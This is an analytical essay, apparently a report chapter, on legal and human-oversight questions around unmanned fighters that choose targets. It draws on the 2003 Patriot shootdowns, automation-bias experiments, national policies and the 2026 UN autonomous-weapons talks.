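**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a bomber flies near an airliner with 180 people on board, and there is a 2% chance that the missile's seeker locks on to the airliner. The expected toll is 3.6 civilian deaths, though the actual toll would be either zero or, if the seeker locked on to the airliner, probably 180. Whether this is excessive depends largely on the advantage of stopping the bomber, which is far greater if it is about to launch cruise missiles at a city than if it is flying home empty.

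Software might estimate the 2%, but it usually can't judge how much the bomber matters to the wider battle, so a person has to weigh the two. Someone approving an attack on one jet can do this for that jet, but someone approving attacks across an area has to do it in advance, for aircraft nobody has seen. They would probably set a cautious limit, such as a minimum distance from any track that might be an airliner.

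**Precautions** are the steps that an attacker must take to avoid harming civilians. The attacker has to do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A manual on air warfare that legal experts prepared at Harvard in 2009 lists evidence that can help verify an aircraft, including sight, radar and infrared signatures, IFF replies, radio warnings and flight plans. The law does not require every kind of evidence each time, because what is feasible depends on the time available and the danger.

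An unmanned fighter may make it feasible to get closer to an unknown aircraft and identify it before firing. Suppose the fighter detects an aircraft 60 km away and could tell a fighter from an airliner by camera at 10 km. At a closing speed of 500 metres per second, the approach takes 100 seconds and brings it well within range of the other aircraft's missiles. A crew could reasonably refuse that risk. An unmanned fighter risks only a machine, so its commander has a weaker excuse for firing without looking. The commander could still argue that losing the fighter might let a bomber through, which may be a good reason during a raid but not on a quiet patrol.

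The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet when the aircraft has no link to its operator, because the operator can't call the attack off. The software would then need its own conditions for stopping, such as detecting a civil transponder code that matches a flight plan.

It may be difficult to hold anyone responsible if something goes wrong. If a commander approves an attack on a tank formation and drones hunt for single tanks after it scatters, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander would be to blame for an unlawful attack. The same problem would arise with four jets that split up. A narrower authorisation makes it easier to establish who made the mistake.

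### Australia, Britain, Türkiye and China

None of the four countries has publicly promised that a person will approve every shot by an unmanned fighter. The US Air Force appears to have made that promise for its CCAs.

Britain said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. The latter is close to the broad reading of White's "pilot-defined parameters". A British fighter with permission to attack hostile jets in a marked area could therefore comply, if the limits were tight enough for the circumstances. Britain has also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it defines these as weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement.

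In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia said it relies on a series of controls, from design, legal review and testing to training, rules of engagement and the commander's orders. Under this approach, a person doesn't necessarily have to approve the final shot if the controls together are sufficient. In the MQ-28's test at Woomera, the operator on the radar aircraft did approve the shot. That is stricter than the policy appears to require, but a single test does not show how Australia would use the aircraft in a war.

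In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not affect an unmanned fighter. The ban would cover only weapons that operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. It would not cover a fighter that an operator could recall, even if the fighter chose every target itself.

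Türkiye appears to have published the least of the four about who may authorise a shot. In November 2023 it abstained, as China did, from a UN committee vote in which 164 countries supported a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The abstention shows little about how the Turkish air force will operate the Kızılelma. The air force may have a person approve every attack, but neither Baykar's accounts of the trials nor any published Turkish policy confirms this.

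Most of these statements are too general to settle practical questions, such as whether an aircraft may fire at a new target after losing its link. Some countries, including Australia and Britain but not China, have also signed a non-binding American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It had 58 supporters by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The UN talks after November 2026

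Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

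Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to draft a text, whereas earlier mandates mostly had them discuss, but that text could still be non-binding.

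About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the outcome creates no new restrictions.

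Even a strong treaty might not ban unmanned fighters that choose their own targets. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. An unmanned fighter aims at aircraft, so it would probably be restricted, and the restrictions could limit where and for how long it operates. It might be banned if its software were a neural network whose behaviour nobody could predict well enough.

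The experts' mandate runs to late 2028. By then, Türkiye will have had the Kızılelma in service for two years, and the United States plans to be building its CCAs in quantity. Any protocol that followed would bind only the countries that accepted it.

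## Can a person check the decision in the time available?

In a head-on encounter, a person may have about 20 seconds to check an unmanned fighter's proposed shot, or about five seconds per shot if four fighters send proposals at once. Suppose the fighter detects another jet 48 km away and each flies towards the other at 300 metres per second. They get 600 metres closer every second, so they would meet in 80 seconds.

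The missile has to hit well before then. Suppose the air force wants to destroy the target before it comes within 12 km, which happens 60 seconds after detection. A missile that averages 900 metres per second closes on the approaching target at 1,200 metres per second, so it takes 20 seconds to hit if launched from 24 km. The fighter therefore has to fire within 40 seconds of detection, when the jets are 24 km apart. The times for the steps before launch are illustrative.

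| Step | Duration | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Form a track | 6 s | 6 s |
| Identify the target | 12 s | 18 s |
| Send the request to the operator | 1 s | 19 s |
| **Operator checks and decides** | **20 s** | **39 s** |
| Return the answer and launch | 1 s | 40 s |
| Missile flies | 20 s | 60 s |
| Safety margin | 20 s | 80 s |

If one operator supervises four fighters and all four send a request at once with a 20-second deadline, the operator has five seconds for each. If switching from one display to the next takes two seconds, this drops to 3.5 seconds. With that switching time, an operator who spent ten seconds on each target would finish only one check before the deadline.

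The time the operator has to check the decision depends heavily on the detection range. If the fighter first detects the target at 36 km, perhaps because the target is stealthy, the software's steps take up all the time before launch, leaving the operator none. If a radar aircraft supplies a track at 150 km, the operator has 190 seconds.

The person may also have less than 20 seconds. At 48 km the fighter is already within range of the missile in the earlier examples, so an enemy with the same missile could fire first.

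The fighter can gain time by turning away. A half-turn at 5 g takes about 19 seconds, after which the gap stops shrinking if both jets fly at the same speed. But the fighter's radar then points away from the other jet, and the fighter may be giving up the airspace it was sent to defend. Its commander could also give the operator more time by risking the fighter.

### The British Tornado, March 2003

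Two shootings during the invasion of Iraq show how people supervised an automated weapon under similar pressure. Both involved Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

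On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide and followed the rules of engagement.

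The missing reply was weaker evidence that the aircraft was hostile than it seemed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British investigators thought a better picture would probably have led the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

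The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. A Tornado starting its descent met these criteria. The software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so the Patriot crew could have avoided the mistake by waiting. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

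US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigators listed eight contributory factors, including the state of the transponder. Their explanation is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards exist for that reason.

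### The US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how this happened.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same error and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

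Hawley describes how, after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before it fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

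These accounts are hard to choose between. Hawley led the Army's study of human performance in the shootings, and his team read documents from the official inquiries, but he published this version almost 14 years after the event. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. In both accounts, several people were supervising the system and none stopped the attack. If the later account is right, the officer did not know that he was making the final decision.

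### Why the crews trusted the system

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

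Two of the US Patriot units' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, and people died. The share was this high because enemy missiles were so rare, even though two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. This is the false-alarm problem described in the chapter on identification.

According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information was not included in operator training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own investigators concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills at tracking aircraft had atrophied after 12 years of focusing on ballistic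 missiles.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This would have prevented a battery from shooting down another jet on its own authority, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Hawley judged that the rule removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

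### Experiments on supervising machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

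If operators behaved like those students, they would reject only about a third of the software's false alarms. In the earlier example, the software flagged 9.9 hostile and 9.9 harmless aircraft. An operator who approved attacks on every hostile one and 65% of the harmless ones would permit attacks on about 6.4 harmless aircraft. Harmless aircraft would then make up 39% of those attacked, compared with 50% if every flagged aircraft were attacked. Trained officers may well do better than students.

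But experience doesn't remove the problem. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots made the same kinds of error. Some also remembered confirming signals that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they felt personally accountable did check the automation more often, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence.

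In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to target identification. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse at checking. The participants were members of the public and were not in combat, so the result may not apply to fighter pilots.

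Cummings and Guerlain (2007) studied how many vehicles one person can supervise, using 42 US Navy personnel. Each participant redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

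By that rule, an operator who needs ten seconds per request can handle about four a minute, so four fighters that each send one request a minute would be barely manageable. But enemy jets tend to arrive together, so requests could briefly exceed that rate even if the average did not. Also, the Navy participants were choosing where to send missiles, which is a different task from working out whether a target is an enemy.

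Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of improved Patriot software years after the invasion, particularly when a test departed from its script. Long quiet periods make the work harder. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Is approval under pressure only a formality?

Critics argue that someone who has only a few seconds and sees only what the software displays isn't really deciding anything. Hawley largely agrees. In his experience, officials claimed "positive human control" even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

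An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an AI. The commander's legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. Analysts in the example had already studied the target for 16 hours, whereas an unmanned fighter's operator may be looking at a track less than 20 seconds old. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a targeting database used in Gaza. The Israeli military has called the reported figures baseless.

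But a short check can catch some errors. An operator who knows that a friendly jet has just dropped off the data link could recognise within 20 seconds that an "unknown" track appearing in the same place is that jet. The Patriot crew had three times as long, but they were limited more by what they knew and how they had been taught to use that knowledge than by time.

Being able to cancel an attack is weaker protection than having to approve it. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in 2024, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times. Someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A delay that long would be too late to cancel the attack in the calculation above, where the missile takes 20 seconds to hit.

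An air force could measure whether its operators' approval is a formality by planting mistaken requests in exercises. If an operator approves 100 correct requests, the result is the same whether they checked each one or pressed the button without looking. If the organisers hide 20 friendly aircraft among the requests and the operator rejects only five, the operator has caught a quarter of the errors. The organisers should also count how many enemy aircraft the operator rejects, because someone who refuses every request would catch every planted error.

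### Was the important decision made earlier?

Others argue that people exercise their real judgement beforehand, when they set the area, the time and the types of target. A pilot who launches a missile with its own seeker can't check what the seeker locks on to either, and few people regard that as a loss of human control.

The Tornado case supports part of this argument. The British investigators criticised the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the planned route past the Patriot battery. People had settled all three before the crew had their one minute to decide, and better choices at that stage would have helped more than a few extra seconds at the console. Hawley also accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot, so a high level of automation is sometimes necessary.

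However, those earlier decisions were also the source of the mistake. The people who wrote the criteria had plenty of time but did not allow for a friendly jet with a broken transponder descending towards that battery. Someone setting limits for an unmanned fighter would also have to foresee such cases.

The comparison with existing missiles is also weaker than it looks. The seeker in the earlier example searches an area less than 3 km wide for about seven seconds. An unmanned fighter with advance permission to attack hostile aircraft in a 40 km square for 20 minutes could meet many more aircraft. The comparison would be fair if the area were a few kilometres wide and the permission lasted a minute.

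### Is air combat the easier case?

A third view is that autonomous weapons are more acceptable in the air than on the ground. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that they may work at high altitude, where there is little clutter and sensors can easily tell objects apart. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a soldier may have to judge whether a child by the road is hiding or planting a bomb.

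An aircraft stands out clearly against an uncluttered sky, but finding it is much easier than knowing whose it is. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were also easy to distinguish from their background, and the coalition's own aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. There are fewer civilians in the air than on the ground, but a single mistake can kill hundreds of them, as it did when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people.

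People also make this mistake without automation. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO, 1997). The F-15 pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them but mistook them for Iraqi ones. A fair test of an unmanned fighter would therefore compare its error rate with that of pilots in the same conditions. If the software made fewer mistakes, requiring human approval might lead to more deaths, unless the person and the software tended to make different mistakes.

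Ramos's own error on the ground shows that sources can agree and still be wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

### Who is responsible for a wrong shot?

Nobody was disciplined for the Tornado, and Central Command also decided against disciplinary action over the F/A-18. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order about the launchers in the F/A-18 case. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young operators responsible.

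After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy removed the captain from command. But the investigators wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting, TWZ reported. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk. The Navy did not publish the other penalties, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the blame.

Software developers far from the battlefield may share responsibility for accidents involving their software. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the causes often lie in how the armed forces buy software, since operators may get to comment only when it is too late to change the design. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent.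 The soldiers at the console could hardly have been expected to find the error themselves.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, hold that responsibility exists at every level, from setting up the system to reviewing its actions afterwards. This is reasonable, but if everyone is responsible, each person can point to somebody else. It would be better to assign each decision to a named person in advance:

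- The operator answers for ignoring a clear warning that there was time to act on.
- The commander answers for the limits of the attack, and for giving one operator more aircraft than that person could supervise.
- The developers and testers answer for faults they knew about, or should have found, and did not report.
- The officials who approved the aircraft for service answer for accepting weak evidence that it was safe.

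Under this division, an operator who had five seconds and a misleading display would bear little of the blame for a wrong shot, and most of it would fall on whoever limited the check to five seconds. The state remains responsible to the victims in any case.

### What the operator needs to see

For the check to be worth much, the operator needs information that could change the decision. A red symbol marked "hostile" only repeats the software's conclusion. The cases above suggest that a useful display would show:

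- which sensor produced the track, how old it is, and whether it has ever been interrupted
- the evidence for and against the identification, with a warning if several reports come from the same source
- whether IFF and the data link are working, for instance by showing when a known friendly aircraft last replied
- any friendly or civil aircraft near the target or in the area the missile's seeker will search
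- how often the software has been wrong about similar targets in similar airspace
- how much time is left, and whether the fighter will fire or hold if the operator does nothing
- exactly what the next command will do, so that nobody launches a missile by asking for it to be made ready

The Cove proposes that the operator read out the software's confidence, the model's name and the origin of its data before the commander approves a strike. The origin of the data is probably the most useful of these, because a confidence of 94% means little if the tests had an unrealistic share of enemies.

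Annett and Giordano add that warnings must come early enough for a person to respond, that the means of stopping an attack must work immediately, and that the system must record its own steps and the operator's. People must also be willing to object. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes of the Gettysburg shooting, meaning the crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

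Reading the seven items takes 17.5 seconds, at 2.5 seconds each. An operator supervising one aircraft has 20 seconds, which is just enough, but an operator supervising four has only five seconds for each. Designers could save time by showing only the items that look wrong, but then the operator would depend on the software to detect its own mistakes.
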